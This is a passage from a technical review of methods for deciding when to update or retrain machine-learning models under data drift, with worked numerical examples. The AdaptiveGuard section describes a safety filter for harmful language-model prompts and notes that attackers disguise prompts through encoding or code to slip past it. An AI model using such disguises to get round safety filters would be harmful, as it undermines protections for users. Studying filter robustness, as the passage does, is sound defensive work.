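$L_{\text{in}}$ is the gap between two separate samples of training images, so it serves as a noise floor. $\bar L_t$ is a running average of the gap itself, with each new batch weighted 0.01. The first condition tests how large the gap is, and the second tests how fast it is changing.

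Each condition handles cases that the other misses. Suppose the gap jumps to three times its normal level and the updates do little to reduce it. After about 260 batches, the running average is within 5% of the gap, so the rate condition alone would stop the updates while the gap was still about three times its normal level. The rate condition also misses slow drift. If the gap doubles evenly over 4,000 batches, it never exceeds its running average by more than about 2.5%, but the level condition turns updates on after 400 batches. The level condition misses a rise from 0.6 to 1.0 times the normal level, which the rate condition detects immediately.

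Yoo and colleagues tested the gate on COCO-C, which presents 15 kinds of image corruption in sequence, and on SHIFT, a set of simulated driving scenes with changing weather and light. Both streams end with images like those in the training data. The table gives the detectors' scores on those final images in mean average precision (a score from 0 to 100 for finding and labelling objects).

| Stream and network | No updates | Update on every batch | Gated | Share of batches with an update |
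|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-C, Swin-T | 43.0 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 12% |
| COCO-C, ResNet-50 | 44.2 | 41.8 | 42.8 | 10% |
| SHIFT, Swin-T | 45.9 | 44.3 | 45.9 | 40% |
| SHIFT, ResNet-50 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 45.0 | 58% |

The gated detector did better than the constantly updated one in three of the four cases. Over the whole stream, gating lowered the score by 0.3 to 1.0 points on COCO-C and raised it by 0.2 to 0.3 on SHIFT. This is some of the most direct evidence that skipping updates can protect old performance. But the detectors kept adapting during the last part and could recover some of what they had lost, so this is not a pure test of forgetting.

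A small gap also doesn't guarantee good predictions. When Yoo and colleagues trained the Swin-T detector only to reduce this gap, its average score on COCO-C fell from 17.7 to 16.7. The full method also aligns the features of each class, but the gate uses only the overall mean. On the factory line, if the features of the scratched housings, which make up 2% of the total, moved by 5 units, the overall mean would move by only 0.1.

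### Signals from a frozen copy

Two systems that label every pixel of a street scene used a frozen copy of the model to decide when to update. *Online Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation in Ever-Changing Conditions* (Panagiotakopoulos, Dovesi and colleagues, 2022) tracked the copy's average confidence. The confidence level shows roughly how far conditions are from the training data, and whether it is rising or falling shows if they are coming back or getting further away.

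This system never stops updating and uses the signal to select the *teacher*, the model whose predictions serve as pseudo-labels. The original model is the safer teacher near the training conditions, and the most recently adapted one is more useful in heavy rain. The hybrid version selects the teacher by the level of confidence when confidence is very high or very low, and by whether it is rising or falling in between.

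In a simulated storm that built up and then cleared, the original model scored 64.5 in clear weather and 18.5 in the heaviest rain. The score is mean intersection over union, which measures how well predicted and true regions overlap, with 100 as a perfect score. With the adapted model as the only teacher, the system reached 41.2 in the heaviest rain but only 53.3 when clear weather returned. With the hybrid switch, it reached 42.2 in the heaviest rain and 64.8 when the weather cleared. Part of this recovery came from replay, since the hybrid version returned to only 57.5 without its memory of 1,000 training images.

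Botet Colomer, Dovesi and colleagues (2023) used a similar signal to turn training off altogether. They warn that continuing to adapt when conditions haven't changed brings no further gain and might cause significant forgetting of earlier conditions. They also distrust a model's confidence as a signal, because it becomes unreliable far from the training data. Their system, HAMLET, attaches a small prediction head to the first layers of a frozen copy of the model and measures how much the head's output disagrees with the live model's.

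HAMLET averages this disagreement over short stretches of the stream and stores a level $B$. When a new average $A$ differs from $B$ by more than a threshold $z$, the system sets $B$ to $A$ and trains for a number of steps proportional to $|\Delta B|/z$, so larger changes get more training. Comparing each average with a stored level lets small changes add up. If $z=0.2$, $B=1.00$ and the next averages are 1.08, 1.16 and 1.24, the third triggers training. A pure rate gate, which compares only neighbouring averages, would miss this drift at the same threshold because each step is only 0.08. Since the disagreement depends partly on the live model, training that model can also change the signal.

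HAMLET's strategies for limiting training made it more than five times as fast and reduced its accuracy by less than 2.6%. Later gates apply the same ideas of level and rate to other quantities.

### SAIL: rebuilding a context when clusters change

*Sparse Adaptation for In-Context Learning on Data Streams* (November 2026) describes SAIL, a system for tabular foundation models. These networks have trained on many tables of data and classify a new row by comparing it with labelled rows in their context. SAIL updates a model by replacing the context, without changing the weights. Between updates, the model reuses stored intermediate results for the context, so each prediction takes less computation.

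SAIL represents each class with many small clusters instead of one prototype. Each cluster $k$ has a centre and a weight $w_k$. A new labelled example adds 1 to the weight of every cluster of its class within a fixed radius and pulls the centres of those clusters slightly towards itself. If no cluster of its class is within the radius, the example starts a new one. All weights decay over time, with a half-life of 10,000 examples in most of the experiments, and SAIL deletes clusters whose weight falls too low.

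The alarm compares the current clusters with those at the last update, $t_0$. Let $W_c$ be the total weight of class $c$, $W$ the total over all classes, and $p_k=w_k/W_c$ the share of its class that cluster $k$ holds. The *mass discrepancy* is

$$\Delta_{\text{mass}}=\sum_c\frac{W_c^{(t)}}{W^{(t)}}\,\delta_c,\qquad \delta_c=\frac12\sum_k\big|p_k^{(t)}-p_k^{(t_0)}\big|,$$

with $\delta_c=1$ if the class was missing at either time. A cluster that exists at only one of the two times has a share of zero at the other.

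Suppose good housings formed two clusters at the last update, 80% silver and 20% black, and are now split 50–50. Then $\delta$ for the good class is 0.3. Suppose also that scratched housings were split evenly between short and long scratches, and now 50% have short scratches, 30% have long ones and 20% fall in a new cluster. Their $\delta$ is 0.2. If the good class has 98% of the weight, the mass discrepancy is 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.2, or about 0.30. This is above the threshold of 0.10 used in the main comparison of signals, so the change would trigger an update.

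SAIL then runs as follows:

1. Predict a batch of 100 examples with the stored context.
2. When the labels arrive, update the clusters and feed the errors to ADWIN.
3. If the mass discrepancy exceeds its threshold, build a new context. Each class gets a number of places proportional to its weight, and each place goes to the latest example in one of the most recently updated clusters.
4. If ADWIN detects a change in the error rate, search backwards for the point where the change began. Rebuild the clusters from the examples since then, using at least 200, and build a new context.

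The formula misses some changes that matter for a factory. Even if every scratched housing moved to a new cluster, the discrepancy would rise by only 0.02, because the class has so little weight. If a worn tool raised the share of scratched housings from 2% to 20% while each class looked the same, the discrepancy would stay at zero, even though a context of 200 examples should then contain 40 scratched housings instead of 4. Slow drift can also move a cluster's centre without changing any weights. ADWIN may detect some of these changes, but only after the error rate rises. SAIL also needs a true label for every example, which is far more labels than the inspector can supply.

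The experiments covered 12 streams, selected from 80 because they drifted or were hard to predict from earlier data. The table compares four triggers, each with a context of at most 200 examples.

| Trigger for a new context | Average accuracy | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| ADWIN on errors | 69.0% | 5.0 ms |
| Every 300 examples | 74.5% | 7.3 ms |
| ADWIN and every 300 examples | 77.8% | 7.0 ms |
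| ADWIN and mass discrepancy | 78.0% | 5.9 ms |

Adding the mass signal to error monitoring gains nine points, but adding a simple schedule gains almost as much. The mass signal takes less time than the schedule, probably because it triggers fewer updates, since the last two rows used contexts of nearly the same size. The error rate also fell more after updates triggered by the mass signal than after scheduled ones.

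A variant of SAIL that replaces mass discrepancy with another signal, the share of cluster weight out of the context's reach, matched its accuracy with fewer updates. Mass discrepancy may therefore not be the best signal even within SAIL.

With a plain sliding window of 1,000 examples, accuracy fell from 80.2% with an average of 124 updates per stream to 76.9% with 62 and 72.8% with 31. SAIL reached 81.7% with a budget of 1,200 clusters, which gave an average context of about 700 examples. Unlike weight updates, context updates let an operator who saves the old context restore the old behaviour exactly. Because context updates don't change the model's weights, SAIL's results provide no evidence about forgetting in those weights.

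### Evidence that leaks away

Both level and rate can rise because of one bad batch. Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta (2026), in *Black-Mamba*, deal with this by accumulating evidence. Their system forecasts time series such as exchange rates and road traffic. It turns each prediction error into a surprise score $s_t$ and keeps a leaky sum,

$$u_t=\lambda u_{t-1}+s_t,$$

with $\lambda=0.97$ by default. When $u_t$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, the system takes one gradient step on a small adapter and reduces the sum. The rest of the network stays frozen.

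Suppose $\tau=10$. A faulty sensor that produces a surprise of 2 for three steps brings the sum to 5.8, which is too low to trigger an update, and the sum then halves every 23 steps. Drift that produces a lasting surprise of only 0.5 raises the sum towards $0.5/(1-0.97)$, or 16.7, and triggers an update when the sum crosses the threshold after 31 steps.

The leak also means that surprise below $\tau(1-\lambda)$, or 0.3 here, never triggers an update, however long it lasts. CUSUM would eventually detect any sustained rise above its slack term.

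Soriano and colleagues show that if the surprise scores average zero without drift and never exceed $b$ in size, the chance that the sum is above the threshold at a given step is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\tau^2(1-\lambda^2)}{2b^2}\right).$$

With $\tau=10$ and $b=1$, the bound is about 5%. Like ADWIN's bound, it applies to each step separately. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would require a threshold of about 17.7, which would raise the smallest lasting surprise that could trigger an update to 0.53.

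In experiments on seven synthetic streams, Black-Mamba made 52% as many updates as a version that updated at every step, or about 1.5 million fewer. On the six streams that also had a frozen model for comparison, it achieved 98.9% of the improvement over the frozen model that constant updating achieved. It updated more often where the forecasts were worse, but it still updated at 35% to 43% of steps in the easiest quarter of each stream.

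Constant updating had a squared error 0.3% to 0.8% lower than Black-Mamba's on six of the seven streams. These six covered gradual change, recurring seasons and distinct regimes, each with and without added noise. Nearly every example there carried some information about the current state, so skipping any of them raised the error slightly. On the seventh stream, which mixed long easy stretches with short bursts of corrupted data and a later lasting change, Black-Mamba's error was 0.1% lower. Soriano and colleagues attribute this to the corruption leaking away before it can trigger an update. The overall error is consistent with that explanation but doesn't show whether the gate stayed shut during the bursts.

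The results on real data are less encouraging. On road traffic, constant updating was ahead by at most a few thousandths of a percent. On exchange rates 720 steps ahead, constant updating had a squared error 1.8% higher than Black-Mamba, which updated at only 9% of steps. The paper presents this as the clearest benefit of selective updating, but the frozen model had almost the same error as Black-Mamba (1.610 against 1.611), so Black-Mamba apparently did well by hardly changing the model. At the three shorter horizons, the differences were not statistically significant.

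All these figures measure forecasts on the current stream. They show that a gate can skip half the updates with little loss of accuracy, but not whether it reduces forgetting or whether updating at a random half of the steps would work as well.

### Updating only on unfamiliar inputs

Some gates judge each input separately. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a safety filter that blocks harmful prompts before they reach a language model. Attackers keep finding new ways to disguise such prompts, such as encoding them or hiding them in computer code, and a filter that has seen only plain English misses many of the disguised prompts.

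The AdaptiveGuard filter stores the mean embedding of safe prompts, the mean embedding of unsafe prompts, and a shared covariance. It computes the Mahalanobis distance from a new prompt to each mean. The filter treats the prompt as unfamiliar, and takes a training step on it, only if the smaller distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the distances in the training data. Each step trains only small low-rank additions to the filter's weights.

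After updates on about 50 prompts from one type of attack, the filter's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) on familiar prompts was 85% to 86%, and it varied by at most 0.4 points during the updates. This is good retention, but the experiment restarted from the original filter for each of the ten attack types, so it shows the effect of a short run of updates rather than months of them. It also didn't test the filter without the gate. When Yang and colleagues instead trained all the weights on the same prompts, the score on familiar prompts was 80%, so the low-rank updates probably explain a good part of the retention.

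The gate also has no persistence condition, so a single strange prompt can trigger an update. On the factory line, the glove on the belt would trigger a training step. Based on the precision and recall that Yang and colleagues report, the gate flags roughly 3% of familiar prompts as unfamiliar. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, ordinary prompts would trigger more than 30 times as many updates as attacks would. The retention experiment did not test the effect of these false alarms, because it used only attacks that the gate had correctly detected.

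### Testing an update before keeping it

The gates described so far run before an update and determine whether it happens. With some labelled data, an operator can instead train a candidate model and keep it only if it is better than the current one. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *SHIFT-JEV* with language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the topic of a customer's message.

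When labelled examples from new conditions arrive, SHIFT-JEV trains on 300 of them together with replayed older examples. Larger measured shifts loosen the penalty that ties the new model to the old one. The gate then works in stages:

1. Halfway through training, compare the candidate with the current model on 80 held-out examples. If the system has detected no shift and the candidate wins no more examples than it loses, stop.
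2. After training, apply a sign test to both the half-trained and the fully trained candidate. The test counts only the held-out examples that exactly one of the two models gets right. A candidate passes if its lead over the current model would arise by chance with a probability below 10%.
3. Reject any candidate whose accuracy on stored examples from earlier conditions has dropped by more than 5 points.
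4. Deploy the best remaining candidate, or keep the current model if there is none.

For example, if the candidate wins 12 examples and loses 5, equally good models would show such a lead 7% of the time, so the candidate passes. If it wins 10 and loses 5, the chance is 15%, and the gate rejects the candidate despite a gain of more than 6 points.

The experiment had four stages: bank customers' questions, a control stage with fresh data from the original tasks, financial tweets, and requests that often matched none of the options. The control stage tested an unnecessary update, which most studies of forgetting leave out. In the three runs on the smaller model (0.6 billion parameters), the half-trained candidate from this stage scored 0 to 3.8 points below the current model. A loss of 3.8 points is only three examples out of 80, so this is weak evidence of harm, but it shows that the update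 brought no benefit. The gate rejected this update in every run and accepted the updates from the other three stages.

By the paper's measure of forgetting, the smaller model's accuracy on earlier conditions rose by 2.1 points after later stages with the gate and fell by 1.6 points without it. Final average accuracy was 70.5% with the gate and 69.3% without it, although the gated version was ahead in only two of three runs. Removing replay had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by 4.8 points. Saeed and colleagues therefore describe the gate as mainly a safeguard against useless updates.

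The experiments also included an older gate that updated the model only if the data had drifted or the model had got worse. It never updated the model on the last stage, because accuracy there was no lower than before. Yet training on that stage raised accuracy by 17 to 26 points. A drift signal that can detect lost accuracy still can't measure how much accuracy the model could gain.

On the larger, 4-billion-parameter model, the test was too strict. It rejected the update on financial tweets in all three runs, because gains of 2.5 to 7.5 points were not significant with 80 examples. The gated model ended at 65.9% on that task, while methods without a gate reached 68.7% to 73.0%. Its average over all tasks was 0.4 to 1.4 points below theirs.

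More held-out labels would make the sign test more likely to accept a better candidate. If a candidate wins 10% of examples and loses 5%, the test needs about 270 examples for an 80% chance of accepting it. At four labels an hour, the factory's inspector would need 68 hours to collect them.

### A combined gate for prototypes

These ideas can be combined into a gate that uses the movement of a class prototype. The example below follows the scratched housings in windows of 50, with 64-dimensional embeddings of unit variance from a frozen encoder. The level $T_k$ in window $k$ is the squared distance from the reference prototype, and the rate $R_k$ is the squared distance from the previous window's prototype, each minus the amount expected from noise. The gate opens if all of the following hold:

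- **Level:** $T_k$ is more than three standard deviations above zero.
- **Persistence:** the level condition has held for three windows in a row.
- **Rate:** $R_k$ is *less* than three standard deviations above zero, so the class has stopped moving.
- **Cooldown:** at least four windows have passed since the window of the last update.

The object detector updates in many small steps, so fast movement is a good reason for it to start. The rate condition here is the reverse, because a factory that retrains its classifier in full needs recent examples that will still be representative next week and so has reason to wait until the movement slows.

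With a reference of 1,000 examples, the limit is 0.71 for the level and 1.36 for the rate. In the invented stream below, a smear on the lens lasts one window, a new alloy arrives over two windows, and later a worn tool changes the shape of the scratches.

| Window | Event | Level | Rate | Windows in a row above the level limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | No update |
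| 2 | None | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | No update |
| 3 | Smeared lens | 4.3 | 4.2 | 1 | Wait |
| 4 | Lens clean again | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0 | No update |
| 5 | New alloy begins to arrive | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1 | Wait |
| 6 | New alloy takes over | 8.9 | 2.0 | 2 | Wait |
| 7 | None | 9.2 | −0.1 | 3 | **Update** |
| 8 | None | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | Cooldown |
| 9 | Worn tool | 4.1 | 3.9 | 1 | Cooldown |
| 10 | None | 3.8 | −0.3 | 2 | Cooldown |
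| 11 | None | 4.2 | 0.2 | 3 | Cooldown |
| 12 | None | 4.0 | 0.1 | 4 | **Update** |

After the first update, windows 6 and 7 become the new reference because they show the class in its new position. This reference has only 100 examples, so the level limit rises to 1.02. Without a new reference, the level would stay near 9 and the gate would open again as soon as the cooldown ended. The factory should also keep the original reference to measure how far the class has moved in total.

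The gate makes two updates. A gate that opened whenever the rate was high would make five, in windows 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9. Two of those would respond to the smear appearing and disappearing, and the two for the alloy would happen before the class had settled.

The gate delays updates. A window of 50 scratched housings takes about two hours to fill, so the update for the new alloy comes up to six hours after the alloy first arrives. The cooldown delays the second update by one more window, although every other condition is already met in window 11. The gate also needs an exception for a class that keeps moving quickly, because the rate condition would otherwise block updates indefinitely. For example, the gate could open after six windows above the level limit, regardless of the rate.

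The prototypes' weaknesses remain whatever limits are chosen. The gate still misses a tightened specification, or scratched housings that have drifted into the good class. It also opens for a large but harmless movement. An acceptance test like SHIFT-JEV's would catch that last mistake if the inspector can supply enough labels.

None of the systems described above both uses the movement of class prototypes to gate weight updates and measures forgetting with and without the gate. The object detector comes close, but its gate uses the overall feature mean. AdaptiveGuard compares single prompts with fixed class means and has no ungated version. SAIL tracks the structure of each class but does not update the weights. The argument that a prototype gate protects against forgetting therefore relies on combining separate findings. A direct test would run the same stream with the gate on, with the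 gate off, and with as many updates as the gated run but at random times, and then measure accuracy on old data.

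## Weighing the cost of an update against the cost of waiting

Most of the gates in the last section open at statistical limits, such as three standard deviations or a 10% sign test. Those limits don't account for the consequences of a mistake. A factory that can retrain its classifier in ten minutes should act on weaker evidence than one that needs a week of validation, even if the drift is the same.

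### The cost threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that the data have shifted, $C$ the cost of an update, and $B$ the loss from leaving a stale model in place. An update costs $C$ whether or not there was a shift. Waiting costs $B$ if there was a shift and nothing otherwise, so on average it costs $pB$. Updating is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{C}{B}.$$

If an update costs 200 and running a stale model loses 1,000, the factory should update when the probability that the model is stale exceeds 20%. At 25% it should update, even though the update will probably turn out to be unnecessary.

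An update can also cause forgetting, so its full cost includes the expected loss $F$ from forgetting. The threshold becomes $(C+F)/B$. If $F$ is 100, the threshold rises to 0.3, so at 25% the factory should wait.

*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) proposes the basic rule to replace both fixed schedules and purely statistical alarms. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (Katz, 2026) writes the threshold differently, as $c_{\text{churn}}/(c_{\text{churn}}+c_{\text{wait}})$. The two versions agree because the second counts only how much more the worse action costs than the better one. If waiting through a shift costs 1,000 and updating costs 200, the excess cost of waiting is 800, and 200/(200 + 800) is again 0.2.

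The costs are usually guesses. Katz recommends halving and doubling them to see whether the decision changes. In the factory example, changing one cost can move the basic threshold anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, and changing both can move it anywhere from 0.05 to 0.8. At a probability of 0.9, the factory can update without better estimates, but at 0.25 the decision depends on them.

A drift test does not output the probability $p$. Suppose 1% of windows contain a shift, and a test detects 80% of shifts with a 5% false-alarm rate. By Bayes' theorem, an alarm raises the probability of a shift to only 14%, below the 0.2 threshold for an update. If the shift persists and the next window gives independent evidence, a second alarm raises the probability to 72%. Katz also suggests assuming a higher prior probability around known events. If a change of supplier raises the prior from 1% to 10%, a single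 alarm raises the probability of a shift to 64%.

### Where the simple rule fails

The rule assumes that an update repairs the whole loss. If it repairs only a fraction $r$, the threshold becomes $(C+F)/(rB)$. With $r=0.5$, the threshold of 0.3 doubles to 0.6. With $r$ below 0.3, the threshold exceeds 1, so no probability is high enough to justify an update. $r$ can be this low when the training window still holds mostly old data, or when the problem is a smeared lens that needs cleaning.

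$B$ also depends on how long the model would stay stale. In Katz's example, an update costs $1,000 and a stale model loses $500 a day, so Katz concludes that retraining pays if the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days. That is correct if the shift is certain. If the probability of a shift is 50%, the break-even point is four days.

More importantly, the factory can usually wait for more evidence before deciding whether to update. Suppose the loss of 1,000 consists of 100 a day for ten days, and the inspector will know by tomorrow whether the data have shifted. If we ignore forgetting and set the probability of a shift at $p=0.25$, waiting a day costs 25 on average. The factory then pays 200 for the update only if there was a shift, which adds 50 on average. The total is 75, compared with 200 for updating today. Updating today is better only if $p$ exceeds about 0.67. Real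 labels give weaker evidence than the inspector's answer, so the right threshold is between 0.2 and 0.67.

Looking only one period ahead causes the opposite mistake. Tomorrow's loss of 100 is less than the update cost of 200, so a rule that compares those two numbers will never trigger an update, even when the shift is certain and permanent.

### Learning debt

Katz uses the term *learning debt* for the gap between a deployed model and a copy that has kept learning since the last update. The copy, or *shadow model*, can be much smaller than the deployed one. If the shadow does clearly better on recent data, the process has probably changed and an update should help. If both do badly, the cause may be faulty labels or a broken camera. The comparison therefore gives some evidence about $r$ as well as $p$.

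The exact definition applies to Bayesian models, which keep a probability distribution over their parameters, the posterior. Learning debt is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the shadow's posterior to the deployed one,

$$D_t=\int \pi_{\text{shadow}}(\theta)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{shadow}}(\theta)}{\pi_{\text{deployed}}(\theta)}\,d\theta,$$

which is zero when the two are identical.

This number grows even without drift, because the shadow becomes more certain as it trains on more data. For a model that estimates one average with a known spread, the expected divergence is $\tfrac12\ln(n_1/n_0)$, where the deployed model learned from $n_0$ examples and the shadow from $n_1$. If the deployed model learned from 300 examples and the shadow from 1,300, the expected debt is 0.73 without any drift. Katz therefore takes the square root of the divergence and subtracts its usual value for a deployed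 model of the same age.

The test used simulated regression data over 200 periods, with abrupt, gradual and variance shifts. The total cost was the number of retrains times the cost of each, plus the deployed model's excess loss relative to the shadow. A tuned threshold on age-adjusted debt beat a tuned calendar in all 72 settings with drift. It also beat a tuned CUSUM on prediction scores in 58 settings, but its cost was only 2.5% lower on average. CUSUM did better when the cost of retraining was very low.

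Two more elaborate policies predicted the next period's excess loss and retrained if it exceeded the cost of retraining. Their cost was about 15% higher than that of CUSUM. A likely reason is that they predicted only one period ahead, whereas the simple threshold was tuned over the whole run.

The shadow is also a questionable standard. It started with 300 examples, received five more per period, and apparently gave old and new data equal weight. After a shift, new data would take at least 60 periods to make up half of its training data. Any loss that the deployed model shared with the shadow counted as zero.

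### Forecasting accuracy before deciding

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, published at ICML, deal with the problem of the time horizon directly. Let $e_{i,t}$ be the error rate at time $t$ of a model trained at time $i$. Over $T$ steps with $R$ retrains, the total cost in units of prediction errors is

$$\alpha R+\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_{i(t),t},$$

where $i(t)$ is the time of the latest retrain and $\alpha$ is the cost of a retrain divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one step wrong. If the factory sorts 9,600 housings per step, a wrong verdict costs 0.25 and a retrain costs 200, then $\alpha=200/2{,}400$, or 0.083. A retrain pays for itself if it lowers the error rate by 8.3 percentage points for one step or by 0.83 points for ten.

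The best schedule depends on future error rates, including those of models that don't exist yet. The method, called UPF, forecasts them:

1. Collect the measured error rates of past models on the data that came after their training.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts an error rate from the training time, the test time, the model's age, and how far the average features moved between the two latest datasets.
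3. Turn each prediction into a probability distribution, to allow for forecasting errors.
4. Add up the costs to the end of the horizon, once for retraining now and once for keeping the model. Both totals include the later retrains that the same rule would make.
5. Retrain if doing so gives the lower 95th percentile of total cost.

Using the 95th percentile instead of the median guards against unlucky outcomes, and it lowered the cost on five of the six datasets in that comparison. However, UPF treats its forecasting errors as independent, so if the regression overestimates the performance of every future model, the range of total costs will be too narrow.

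Regol and colleagues tested UPF on seven datasets, each with seven steps of history followed by eight steps of decisions. They averaged the cost over a range of values of $\alpha$. They report that UPF had the best trade-off on all seven datasets, but in their results CARA, an earlier cost-aware method, did slightly better on flight delays. UPF's advantage over the next-best method was 18% on wildlife photographs, 8% on a synthetic dataset with concept shift and 5% on electricity prices. On the other three, it was less than half a percent.

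The electricity results show how the decisions change with the price of a retrain.

| Method | Retrains at $\alpha=0.9$ | Total cost | Retrains at $\alpha=0.1$ | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN (5% level) | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| CARA | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

ADWIN ignores the cost of retraining, so it retrains equally often in both cases. UPF responds to that cost, but when it is low, UPF still retrains less than half as often as it should. The version of ADWIN in this test monitored the distribution of labels, but on all seven datasets UPF also had a lower cost than FHDDM, which monitors the model's own performance. On electricity prices, the average cost over all values of $\alpha$ was 2.58 for UPF and 3.15 for the better of two FHDDM settings.

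Errors in $\alpha$ also had little effect on UPF. Only large errors raised its cost by more than 1%, and overestimates did more harm than underestimates. But that test used a dataset of game reviews on which the main methods hardly differed, so a wrong $\alpha$ could do little harm. On the same dataset, when the retraining cost was low, UPF retrained the right number of times but at the wrong moments.

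Regol and colleagues provide a quick check by proving that the best schedule over $T$ steps contains at most $T-\sqrt{\alpha/L}$ retrains, where $L$ limits how much the error rates of models from consecutive steps can differ. With eight steps, $L=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.64$, the bound is zero, so the operator can stop monitoring. The bound is conservative. On one synthetic dataset, it ruled out retraining only above $\alpha=0.96$, although the best schedule already contained no retrains at about $\alpha=0.5$.

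### Spending a fixed update budget

An operator may know how many updates the hardware can handle without knowing how much harm an error does. *RCCDA* (Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents an update rule for this situation, based on the model's recent losses and a running record of the resources its updates have used.

The account is a *virtual queue*. If an update costs $c$ and the budget allows an average of $b$ per step, then

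$$Q_{t+1}=\max(0,\;Q_t+c\,u_t-b),$$

where $u_t$ is 1 if the model updates and 0 otherwise. The queue rises with every update and drains at the permitted rate. The loss signal is

$$G_t=K_p\big(f_t-\min_{s\le t}f_s\big)+K_d\,(f_t-f_{t-1}),$$

where $f_t$ is the current loss. The first term is a level, measured from the lowest loss so far, and the second is a rate. The model updates if

$$V G_t\ \ge\ c\,Q_t+\frac{c^2}{2}-bc.$$

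A larger $V$ puts more weight on accuracy and less on the budget. For a cost of 1 and a budget of one update per ten steps, the right-hand side is $Q_t+0.4$. The table shows the rule with $V=10$, $K_p=1$ and $K_d=0.1$. The lowest loss so far is 0.50, and the loss before the first row was 0.52.

| Loss | $VG_t$ | Queue | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.0 | 0.4 | Wait |
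| 0.70 | 2.18 | 0.0 | 0.4 | **Update** |
| 0.65 | 1.45 | 0.9 | 1.3 | **Update** |
| 0.62 | 1.17 | 1.8 | 2.2 | Wait |

If the loss stays at 0.62, the rule allows another update about ten steps later, when the queue has drained enough. The model can therefore make several updates in quick succession after an abrupt shift and make up for them by waiting afterwards.

The signal measures how high the loss is, not how much an update would reduce it. If black housings are simply harder to classify and the loss can never return to 0.50, the rule keeps updating at the budgeted rate without any benefit, and the queue only limits this waste.

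Piaseczny and colleagues prove that the average overspend shrinks towards zero, at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ if the drift continues but stays bounded. Their proof assumes a perfect estimate of each update's benefit, which would require future data, but a simpler argument covers the practical rule. Summing the queue equation over all $T$ steps shows that total spending is at most $bT+Q_T$, and the queue can't grow far because a long queue blocks updates. In the example, if $VG_t$ never exceeds 5.5, the queue never exceeds 6, so the model makes at most 31 updates in 250 steps, compared with the planned 25.

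The experiments used three image datasets and one dataset of customer reviews. New kinds of data, such as sketches instead of photographs, replaced the old ones on various schedules. The budget allowed updates on 10% of steps for images and 1% for text. The table shows average accuracy over the stream for RCCDA and, in brackets, for the best of four other rules with the same budget.

| Dataset | Sudden bursts of new data | Slow, stepwise change |
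|---|---|---|
| PACS (objects in four visual styles) | 72.8% (67.4%) | 72.0% (71.7%) |
| DigitsDG (digits from four sources) | 77.6% (71.9%) | 74.6% (73.3%) |
| OfficeHome (household objects) | 86.9% (82.8%) | 90.0% (89.6%) |
| MEMD-ABSA (reviews) | 81.4% (80.0%) | Not tested |

RCCDA had the highest average in all 19 combinations of dataset and schedule, but its lead was large mainly when the change was sudden. The exact timing of an update matters less when data change slowly.

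Tuning probably explains part of the lead. The researchers chose $K_p$ and $K_d$ separately for most datasets and drift schedules, while the rules that reacted to losses kept one window length and one threshold. A factory can't tune for a drift pattern that it hasn't seen. The researchers also retuned the constants for each budget, and for each level of noise in the loss to keep the update rate near its target. The queue alone may therefore not be enough to keep the rate there in a run of 250 steps. The budget covers only updates, but on PACS the rule also needed the loss on 256 labelled images at every step.

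The rule also doesn't account for forgetting. In a test on PACS where styles came back in turn, the model without replay had 64.6% accuracy on sketches at one point but only 11.7% on photographs. When older examples made up 20% of the training set, accuracy was 62.5% on sketches and 55.1% on photographs. Replay lowered accuracy on the current data by about two points and raised it on the old data by more than 40, but a signal based only on current loss cannot detect that gain.

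### How few updates stable data need

A model can improve by learning from more data even when the data have not shifted, but the simple threshold gives an update no value in that case. Sima, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Retrain Online Models Optimally with Few Updates*, asked how often such a model needs retraining.

The analysis starts with data that never change and are *realizable*, meaning some model in the chosen class would get every label right. Each retrain uses all the data so far. If the expected error never rises as the training set grows, about $\log_2T$ updates in $T$ steps are enough to keep the expected total number of errors to at most twice that of a model that retrains at every step.

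The schedule retrains after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 examples and so on. Let $e(n)$ be the expected error rate after training on $n$ examples. Between example $n$ and example $2n$, the model makes about $n\,e(n)$ errors. A constantly retrained model made at least $\tfrac n2 e(n)$ errors in the *previous* interval, because that interval was half as long and the error rate throughout it was at least $e(n)$. The schedule therefore makes at most twice as many errors in each interval as constant retraining made in the one before, so its total errors are also at most twice those of constant retraining.

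A model that updates each time its number of training examples doubles needs 20 updates for a million examples. If its error rate after $n$ examples is $1/n$, it can be expected to make about 21 errors, compared with 15 if it updated after every example. The argument for doubling assumes only that the error rate falls as examples accumulate, so it also holds if noisy labels keep the error rate from reaching zero. A factory whose classifier learned from 50,000 photographs could, if nothing changes, wait until it has 100,000 before updating.

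Even fewer updates are enough when the error falls more slowly, as $n^{-a}$ with $a<1$. Most errors happen late in the stream, so the early updates can be sparse, and the number of updates needed grows only as $\log\log T$. For 10,000 examples and $a=0.5$, the schedule has three updates, after about 136, 1,585 and 5,412 examples.

"Enough" here means within a constant factor, which can be large. In a test on MNIST digits, the sparse schedule made three to four times as many errors as a model that took a gradient step after every example. That may be too many for a factory where errors are expensive. In the theory, every retrain also counts the same, although the later ones use far more data.

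Drift can greatly increase the number of updates needed. After an abrupt shift, old data mislead the model, so Sima and colleagues start a new series of updates whenever the loss since the last update is higher than chance would explain. Nine such shifts in a million steps lead to ten series of about 17 updates each, or about 170 updates, compared with 20 without drift. Their algorithm must be given the number of shifts in advance, and each stretch between shifts must be realizable.

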